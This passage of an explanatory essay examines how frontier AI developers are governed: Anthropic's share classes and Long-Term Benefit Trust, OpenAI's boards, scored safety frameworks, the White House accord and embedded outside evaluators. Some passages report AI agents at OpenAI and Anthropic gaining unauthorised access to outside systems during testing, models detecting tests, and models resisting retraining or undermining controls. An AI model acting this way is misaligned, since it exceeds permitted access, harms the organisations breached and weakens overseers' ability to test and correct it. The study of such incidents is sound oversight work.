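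OpenAI has separated a few of these roles. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer. His attendance lets the foundation get information without going through the chief executive, which the 2023 board badly needed to do.

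The conditions might not last. If the structure made it hard to list OpenAI's shares at a good price, a critic whom Fortune (2026) interviewed in June would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the agreement. The attorneys general could refuse, but a very large stock market listing would be at stake.

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, sued in 2024, accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. In March 2025 a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, declined to block the planned conversion before a trial, and OpenAI completed its restructuring that October with the case, *Musk v. OpenAI*, still pending. The attorneys general got their conditions because OpenAI wanted their agreement before it acted, whereas Musk was asking a court to interrupt a transaction or undo it later.

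### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Investors bought 1.127 billion Anthropic shares at $83 each in the company's stock market listing, which closed on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The shares belong to one of five classes of stock, which divide money and power in unusual ways.

| Class | Holders | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
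| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, the seven co-founders' company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the founders can win it by themselves. The trust elects the other four in a separate vote, so the two votes can't be added together. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) takes these numbers from the final prospectus.

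The founders' single Class F share now outvotes everyone else for three board seats, a power they did not have before. In early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), holders of common stock elected two of these directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Investors with preferred stock elected the third, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital.

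A majority of the founders must agree on how to use the share. Lichtenberg explains that if they can't, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Issuing more stock does not dilute the share. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but even a founder who gave away 98% would keep a say over the controlling vote. The share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

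The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when the company filed its final prospectus. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. The chair, Neil Shah, is a global health executive. The other members are Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

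Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have, but none of the four made their reputation in it, which supports his view. They may still be good judges of whether a chief executive is being honest with them, the question OpenAI's board faced in 2023. Judging an ambiguous test for dangerous capabilities takes a different skill, and for that they would need advisers who do not report to the chief executive.

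### If the trust wanted a new chief executive

If the trustees concluded that Dario Amodei should no longer run Anthropic, they could not dismiss him directly. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the S-1 states that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees would have to act through the board, where a majority is four votes when every seat is filled. The founders control the election of three directors, so the trust would normally need the votes of all four of its own.

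Those four directors owe their duties to the company and do not take orders from the trust. If one of them thought the trustees were wrong, the trust could replace that director with someone who agreed with them, unless the dissenting director held one particular seat.

凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on TechCrunch's account of the filing, explains the exception. One of the trust's four directors is "designated." If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, she can sit on it because Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement that the committee be independent.

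The trust can therefore freely choose three of the seven directors, and the founders can freely choose another three. The trustees can dismiss the chief executive if the designated director sides with them. If that director sides with the founders, the trustees may have to persuade the company's own employees. This is what Mowshowitz means when he writes that the founders, with the employees, can overrule the trust.

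In 2023 OpenAI's employees overruled its board by threatening to resign. Anthropic's employees can do something similar by voting, which is more orderly and gives the trustees a chance to make their case. Anthropic designed the trust so that its members would have no financial interest in the company, but many employees own its stock. If the trustees wanted a new chief executive because the current one refused to delay a profitable model, the employees would have the deciding vote and could lose a lot of money by agreeing.

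An empty seat would make this harder. In October the trust had filled only three of its four seats on the board, which left it one vote short of a majority even if all its directors agreed. It would have had to elect a fourth director before it could be confident of winning. Amodei could also stay on as a director after being dismissed, because the general vote fills his seat.

### If the founders wanted a different trust

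The founders' 50.1% wins any general vote, but it does not let them abolish the trust's share if they come to regard the trust as a nuisance. Before the listing, according to loops, the charter allowed the trust's stock to be converted into ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes agreed. Delaware law also normally gives a class of stock its own vote on any amendment that would damage its special rights.

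The founders cannot appoint trustees either. They helped choose the first ones, however, and Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could either preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called selecting five people for decisions of this size "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Since trustees now choose each other, the founders' early influence could fade or last for decades. Trustees serve one-year terms, so one who annoys the others can lose the seat quite soon.

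Outsiders could not examine much of this until the company filed for its listing. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, complained that the trust had enormous influence under unpublished terms. An earlier essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, had warned that even well-meaning drafters could easily have left the trust with no practical power. This suspicion was reasonable at the time. The trust was meant to resist investors, but Fortune reported in June that a supermajority of them could end it.

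The listed company's rules make the trust hard to abolish. According to 凤凰网, the trust continues after the founders' control ends unless holders of 85% of the ordinary shares vote to end it, or the trust decides to withdraw and the board approves. Shareholders with slightly more than 15% could block a shareholder vote to end it. Founders who wanted to weaken the trust would do better to leave it in place and contest the designated director's seat, with help from the nominating committee and loyal staff.

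### If shareholders objected to a release

Suppose several pension funds that together hold a third of the Class A shares think Anthropic's next model is too dangerous to release. They can write to the directors and may be able to put a resolution to the annual meeting, but it would almost certainly fail. The prospectus warns buyers, in a passage Lichtenberg quotes, that they generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote". Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company's stock by Zinner's figures, could not vote on the resolution at all.

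The funds would have a chance only if the founders disagreed among themselves. If the founders deadlocked and 60% of the Class A votes supported the resolution, the founders' votes would also be split 60–40 and the resolution would pass, so the ordinary shareholders would decide the outcome. But shareholder resolutions about how to run a business are usually only advisory. A similar deadlock in an election of directors could let the funds help choose three of the seven.

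Shareholders would probably act too late to stop a model's release, because they usually meet once a year and a company can release a model within weeks of finishing its tests. A fund with $2 million in shares could sue, arguing that the directors had failed to balance the public's interests against the company's, but the law is generous to directors who have read the safety report. The fund could instead sell its shares quickly and without anyone's permission, but that would pass them to a buyer who is less worried about the model.

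The alarmed funds would do better to persuade somebody with authority over the release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily decide on it. The board can overrule them because it supervises management, but Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement in the prospectus that they defer to it. Two directors chosen by the trust, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, sit on the board's safety and risk committee. The trust has a direct say only in the unusual case where the company justifies the release mainly by pointing to the danger from its rivals' models.

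### The case for founder control

Founder control is common in technology. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Mark Zuckerberg owns only about an eighth of Meta but has a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026. xAI was also a public benefit corporation until it gave up that status in 2024.

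Anthropic's founders have less freedom than either man. Four of the seven have to agree before they can use their majority, and a trust they do not control elects most of the board. A director the trust elected can oppose Amodei and keep its support, while a Meta director who opposes Zuckerberg can lose the seat at the next election.

The main argument for the Class F share is that it protects Anthropic from impatient investors. If the company held back a model for six months, its revenue could suffer, and a hedge fund might campaign to replace directors or force a sale. The founders' voting majority makes such a campaign almost hopeless. People familiar with the plan gave the same reason in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, saying the extra votes would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. The Information's *Anthropic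 Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that the company had asked its existing shareholders to approve the change. Everyone who bought stock in the listing could also read the terms first.

Investors may not suffer when founders hold extra votes. Ritter found that since 1980, technology companies with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may be partly because investors accept weak votes only from companies they already expect to do well. The figures measure returns to shareholders, not whether founders protected by extra votes take more care over risks to everyone else.

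Shareholders' consent is not enough either, because most of the people a powerful model could harm own no shares and never consented. The share protects the founders from investors whether they delay a dangerous model or release one that frightens investors. According to the filing, which KSL quotes, the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, but it treats accountability as a matter of the founders' character. No voter, regulator or investor can remove them from Founder LLC for being poor stewards.

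Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* is more persuasive on this point. It presents the trust as a way to give directors the accountability and incentives they need when the company's decisions could reach far beyond its own business. The trust can at least replace a director whose answers it does not accept. It could also have protected most of the board from impatient investors without the founders' share, since it already elected four of the seven directors. The share adds control of the other three seats and of general votes, including a vote on selling the company. That control is useful protection against a hostile buyer, but it also gives the founders a dependable bloc on the board if they come into conflict with the trust.

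A founder who cannot lose a shareholder vote is still exposed to commercial pressure. Zinner reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and that $70.7 billion of this falls due within twelve months of 30 September 2026. A long delay to an important model would make these commitments harder to pay. Several suppliers also own stock and have contractual rights that their shares do not give them, though Zinner adds that this is not evidence that any of them has used those rights to put pressure on the company.

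Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as the plan of a company that intends to use AI to build better AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also concludes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside the company, but will not unilaterally slow frontier AI development. The founders' votes will make it easier for them to resist investors who want more speed, but won't help if the founders themselves believe they must not slow down.

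## Safety rules that companies set for themselves

A company's leaders can also restrain themselves by deciding, usually in a safety framework, what they will do about a dangerous model before they have one. It is easier to agree that a model able to help with biological weapons needs strong protection when nobody has such a model ready to sell. Keeping that promise is harder once the model is finished, and the leaders who made the promise can still change it.

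### How a safety framework works

A framework links a danger to a response. For biological weapons, a company might set the capability threshold at the point where a model could significantly help someone with only basic training in biology. Staff test each new model for signs of that ability, ideally with a safety margin, since tests can miss things. If the model crosses the threshold, the company must wait to go further until it has certain safeguards in place, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security that stops thieves from copying the model.

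*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a more demanding version of these rules, which draws on aviation, banking and nuclear power. The company would first state how much risk it accepts, as a probability and a severity of harm. It would then pair each measurable sign of danger with a measurable level of protection, and explain why that level keeps the risk below the stated limit. A company that skips the first step still accepts some risk, but outsiders can't easily tell how much.

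Companies' safety frameworks have had practical effects. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that when recent models crossed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, their developers responded with stronger safeguards.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive ordinarily decides, alone or with one other officer, whether the safeguards are good enough. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officers whom the policy was supposed to bind could therefore propose loosening it.

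### What internal audit adds

Internal auditors can check whether a company follows its own safety rules. In most large companies, they examine how other departments manage risk and report directly to the board. Gomez and colleagues trace the profession back to the 1930s and call it standard in listed companies, financial firms and the public sector. Auditors do not run the safety tests or build the filters, so they have less reason to defend them. A proper audit team also has unrestricted access to the company's records, which few outsiders get. If a chief executive's summary for the board left out ambiguous test results, an auditor who had read the records could tell the directors before they voted.

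Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it or the way the company makes decisions. Testing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires specialists who are in short supply and can delay a release, and its results go out of date as users find new ways around the filters. Audits of security and monitoring are easier and stay useful for longer. Audits of decision-making cost least. An auditor could ask, for instance, who can override a failed test and whether staff objections reach the directors.

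The usual annual audits would be too slow. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a developer could release three models between audits. Quarterly or continuous audits would catch more problems in time, but would interrupt developers and safety staff more often.

Internal auditors have no authority to halt anything, so their value depends on the board they report to. At a company where the founder picks the directors, auditors report problems to people who owe the founder their seats. Gomez and colleagues cite an earlier study by Jonas Schuett, who expected auditors to struggle to stay independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

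### Twelve frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria. For each of the 780 scores, they quoted the framework, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement. Anthropic came top with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

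They also calculated that a company would score 54% overall if it adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to an executive in charge of risk, and the median score on that criterion was also zero. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" without defining them, or committed the company only to "consider" a pause.

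Wording like this also means that even an outsider who has read the framework often can't predict what the company will do, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own staff than as a way to hold the company to account.

The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company would get no credit for excellent auditors if its framework didn't mention them. The evaluators checked whether each commitment was present but didn't judge its quality. Three of them helped to write the standard behind the criteria, and a different standard might have produced higher scores. The evaluators accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But the peer ceiling is harder to dismiss, because at least one AI company had already adopted each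 practice that counts towards it.

California can now fine a large AI developer up to $1 million each time it violates the safety framework it has published, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Companies have a reason to keep their promises vague, because vague promises are harder to violate. They can also rewrite a promise before it becomes inconvenient.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

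Anthropic had the highest score, but it later weakened its most important rule. From 2023 to 2025, its policy committed it not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards were in place. That commitment virtually disappeared from the February 2026 revision, according to Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, an opinion article by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board. Anthropic's chief scientist said it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

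Anthropic's old policy generally required it to stop if safeguards were missing. From 2024, the policy included an exception that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without comparable protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger. Now the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily judge whether the case for going ahead is good enough.

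Anthropic can fairly say that withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than keeping it on paper and breaking it under pressure. But a company with no close rivals loses little by stopping and hardly needs a promise to do so. A promise to stop matters most when rivals are ahead, and by the chief scientist's account, that situation is why Anthropic gave up its pledge.

Before Anthropic loosened its rules, Stelling and colleagues had found other companies making their commitments weaker or less specific without a clear reason. Outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless the company publishes and explains its changes.

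A company can make its promises harder to drop by letting someone else apply them. Meta did this for decisions about posts on its social networks when it created the Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual cases are binding. The board overturned Meta's removal of a video in which the Taiwanese authorities warned about scams, and Meta reversed its decision. But Meta can ignore the board's wider recommendations, and it alone contributes to the trust that pays for the board. The Just Security article recommends that AI companies set up outside bodies with binding powers, chosen independently of the company. It adds that a body that reacts only after harm occurs would be too slow for AI.

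### Why a company may not slow down alone

The chief scientist's argument is familiar in game theory. Suppose companies A and B are equally advanced, and each can slow down or race. In the table, points measure how good each outcome is for a company, counting both its profit and its fear of disaster. The percentages are the risk of a catastrophe. All the numbers are invented.

| | B slows | B races |
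|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3; risk 2% | A gets 0, B gets 4; risk 9% |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0; risk 9% | A gets 1, B gets 1; risk 10% |

If B slows, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. So A is better off racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both race and get 1 point each, when they could have slowed and had 3 each and a much safer world. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

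If company A slows down while company B keeps racing, A loses its last point and the risk falls only from 10% to 9%, because B soon builds much the same thing. The risk could rise if B is more reckless and takes the lead as a result.

The argument is weaker for harms that come from a company's own models. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into other companies' computers during testing. A developer can prevent such break-ins by its own agents if it delays tests until the network is secure, whatever other companies do. The same goes for a model that is secretly loyal to its maker's chief executive. Rivals matter much more when the danger is a customer misusing a capability, because that customer could go to another company.

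The table also assumes that each company would like to race ahead while the other slows. Some chief executives may not want that. If racing ahead alone were worth 2 points instead of 4, each company would prefer to slow down as long as the other did too. The problem would then be trust, because each would need proof that the other had slowed down. In his September essay on pacing the frontier, Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, partly to supply that proof. Karpf reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the essay. Their response suggests that trust may be at least part of the problem, although a company gives up nothing by praising a slowdown that has not begun.

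### The race to the top

If Amodei is right about the race to the top, one company can also change the incentives on its own. Its safety practices would win it customers and recruits, and its rivals would eventually copy those practices.

Suppose that whenever one company slows and the other races, customers and recruits worth 2 points move to the careful one. The company that slows alone then gets 2 points instead of 0, and the racer gets 2 instead of 4. Each company now does better by slowing, whatever the other does. If the customers and recruits who move are worth less than 1 point, both companies still race. Amodei's idea can therefore work for practices that customers or recruits care about and that put a company at little disadvantage. The gains are much less likely to make up for a six-month delay to a company's best model.

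The spread of safety frameworks is some evidence for his view. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by the end of 2025 a dozen companies had one. But governments deserve part of the credit, because many developers promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to write a framework.

The December 2025 evaluation is less encouraging. The median score was only a third of the peer ceiling, and it would have been much closer if companies readily copied each other's best practices. The gap was widest in governance, where companies could have borrowed from other industries and improved without a scientific breakthrough. Copying takes time, and most of these frameworks were still new. But two months later the company with the best score dropped its central pledge because of its competitors, which is the opposite of what a race to the top should produce.

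Karpf thinks Amodei is the wrong person to set the pace. Amodei proposes mandatory outside evaluation at every frontier developer, common rules for developers in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Karpf calls these potentially good ideas and believes Amodei's concern is genuine. But he argues that all three would benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of others. He also argues that Anthropic could revise its proposals whenever they got in its way.

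The February revision shows that this last worry is reasonable. The rest of Karpf's argument is weaker, since a rule can help Anthropic and still make everyone safer. A better test would be whether Anthropic supports rules that would put it at a disadvantage, such as a limit on training its own next model, enforced by someone it didn't choose. If companies are caught in the race that the table describes, even a sincere leader needs a rule that binds rivals, and a company has no authority to impose one, so Karpf does not need to show that Amodei is insincere. Karpf wants the government to impose the rule, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who has argued that the commission could already be much more aggressive.

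### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the US government brought the main American developers together. President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk of xAI, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

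1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

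The accord lets auditors reach the directors without going through the chief executive. On paper, this would be an improvement for many companies, since seven of the twelve frameworks in the 2025 evaluation gave internal auditors no role.

That committee would be much more independent at some companies than at others, since the trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, while Zuckerberg has the votes to choose Meta's. Internal warnings also help only if someone is willing to act on them. According to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

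The accord describes its layers as things that companies "should" do. Some coverage made it sound stricter, including Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, which used the word "must". A company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. Signatories do not have to publish their auditors' findings, so the public may never learn whether the controls work. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves.

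Trump planned to name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested a committee of about ten people, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. By 4 October he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Officials this powerful could pressure companies informally, but an overseer of the accord would have no rule to enforce, because its terms are worded as things companies "should" do.

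The accord also does little about the problem of slowing alone. The companies agreed to monitor and audit their models, and to meet regularly to set standards, but none agreed to delay anything. In the two-company table, A would still get 4 points by racing while B slowed. Audits could make a later agreement to slow down easier to verify, but only if each company could see evidence from its rivals' auditors.

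Supporters of the accord disagreed about how much it had achieved. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president's leadership for companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Zuckerberg took a similar view to Amodei's. The text leaves open turning the measures into law later, but Congress was at an impasse and Trump opposed new federal legislation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the AI race would reduce the risks.

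Public promises can still have some force without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might act against a company that advertised audits it had never carried out. Duball observes that Trump's list of agencies that would deal with bad actors included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but left out the commission.

Rost says that voluntary commitments are what govern the most capable AI systems in practice, but they have the weakest institutional design of the six kinds of AI governance he compares. The accord adds a president's signature to these commitments, but each company still decides whether to keep them.

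### Models that refuse their makers

Developers can also try to build restraint into the model. Some publish a document, sometimes called a constitution, that describes how their AI should behave, and use it in training. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It asks Claude to consider whether people are gaining power through a fair process or through fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections and a free press can still check them, and whether they are acting openly.

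AI may remove a check on power when it replaces soldiers and officials who could have refused an order. A rule that tells a model to refuse such orders is an attempt to restore that check. Anthropic compares the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. The model would refuse before carrying out the order, without waiting for a board meeting or an audit. Because the rule is public, researchers can test whether the model follows it, and an engineer whose boss wants a secret exception knows that the company has publicly promised the opposite.

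A model can refuse to help with a coup only if it recognises what it is taking part in. The planners could divide the work into hundreds of small requests that each look like ordinary logistics or programming. A model that refused everything suspicious would be useless to a legitimate government. Tests cannot settle how a model would behave in a real crisis, because some models can detect when someone is testing them.

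The maker can also retrain a model that refuses an order. An officer can dismiss a soldier who refuses, but cannot change that soldier's conscience and still has to persuade the replacement. All copies of a model come from the same training, so one new training run could remove the refusal from all of them. The people who control training could also build a separate version that does not refuse. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and the company has some specialised models that do not fully fit it.

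Anthropic does not want Claude to resist retraining. Claude may object openly or decline to help, but it should not try to avoid correction by lying, sabotaging the work or escaping. This rule is sensible because a model that had accidentally been trained to have bad values would be extremely dangerous if it fought every attempt to change it. But the rule also lets the people who control Claude's training decide what Claude will refuse.

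A constitution is therefore a better check on people who can use a model than on those who can order its retraining. It could stop a junior employee, a customer or an official who has only the standard version. A chief executive could get around it unless other people had to approve the training run and could refuse. Internal auditors could help by keeping their own record of training runs and repeating the refusal tests on the versions the company's leaders use. They would have to report any change to someone with the authority to halt use of the changed model.

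## How outsiders learn what happens inside: evaluators, employees and journalists

Courts, regulators and boards of trustees can act only on what they know, and frontier developers make most of their important decisions in private. Outsiders depend on evaluators the company lets in, employees who speak up, and journalists who obtain documents or persuade insiders to talk.

Research on ordinary corporate fraud gives a rough idea of how often each kind of source exposes wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They drew the cases from shareholders' lawsuits against companies with at least $750 million in assets, leaving out suits that courts had thrown out or that ended in very small settlements.

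Employees detected 17% of the frauds and journalists 13%. Industry regulators, such as those for aviation or energy, detected 13%, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, 7%. Employees and journalists, most of whom had no duty to look for fraud, together exposed as much of it as the auditors and regulators who did.

These percentages don't carry over directly to AI. The economists could count only discovered frauds that led shareholders to sue, whereas a decision to keep using a badly behaved model may break no law and cost shareholders nothing. The United States also has no federal regulator for AI comparable to those for aviation or energy, so it matters more whether employees, reporters and evaluators can reveal what happens inside AI companies.

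### Evaluators inside the building

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) observes that evaluators often get little time and limited access to the model and to information about it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. An evaluator who has only a week with a finished model is unlikely to find out what went wrong in training.

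Amodei's September essay committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders continuing, employee-like access. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these embedded evaluators would see whatever Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see and publish without the company's editorial control. Sam Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI on the day the essay appeared.

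Anthropic began hosting independent evaluators on 15 October, starting with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, since some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see this information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. It can, however, require METR to redact some sensitive details.

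Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. Its partnership with the consultancy Accenture fits this standard less well. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture earns part of its revenue by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in the technology it will evaluate. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

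OpenAI's programme came a month later and is much narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks.
- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, will send six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.
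- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme, which OpenAI started voluntarily, but concludes that it does not keep Altman's promise. Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees, and says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

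The biggest gap in the assessors' access is conversations with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can publish what it learns from such conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

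OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees not on the list. These are reasonable answers for a pilot, but Von Arx's complaint is about blind spots, and an assessor who doesn't know that a problem exists won't know which employee to ask for.

Preparing for outside scrutiny has already helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic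 might not have found it if it hadn't been preparing to share transcripts with METR. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### How they differ from bank supervisors

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Examiners from the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency have long worked full-time at the largest American banks. Their position differs from the new AI evaluators' in several ways.

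| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | From their agency | Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially | None from OpenAI, which covers computing and equipment |
| Removal | Only by their agency | Anthropic can end the access | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on further access |
| Right to publish | Very little; most findings are confidential | Yes, subject to redactions | Yes, subject to redactions, but nothing on internal-only models |
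| Authority to halt | Their agency can order a bank to stop a practice and can remove executives | None | None |

The AI evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners, which is that they can publish more of what they find. Bank examiners publish hardly anything about individual banks, and American rules generally forbid a bank to reveal its own supervisory rating. Examiners don't need publicity because their agency can give banks orders. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so it has to rely on publicity and on somebody else caring enough to act.

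Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In financial auditing, accountants would normally have to withdraw if they had lived with or dated the people under audit.

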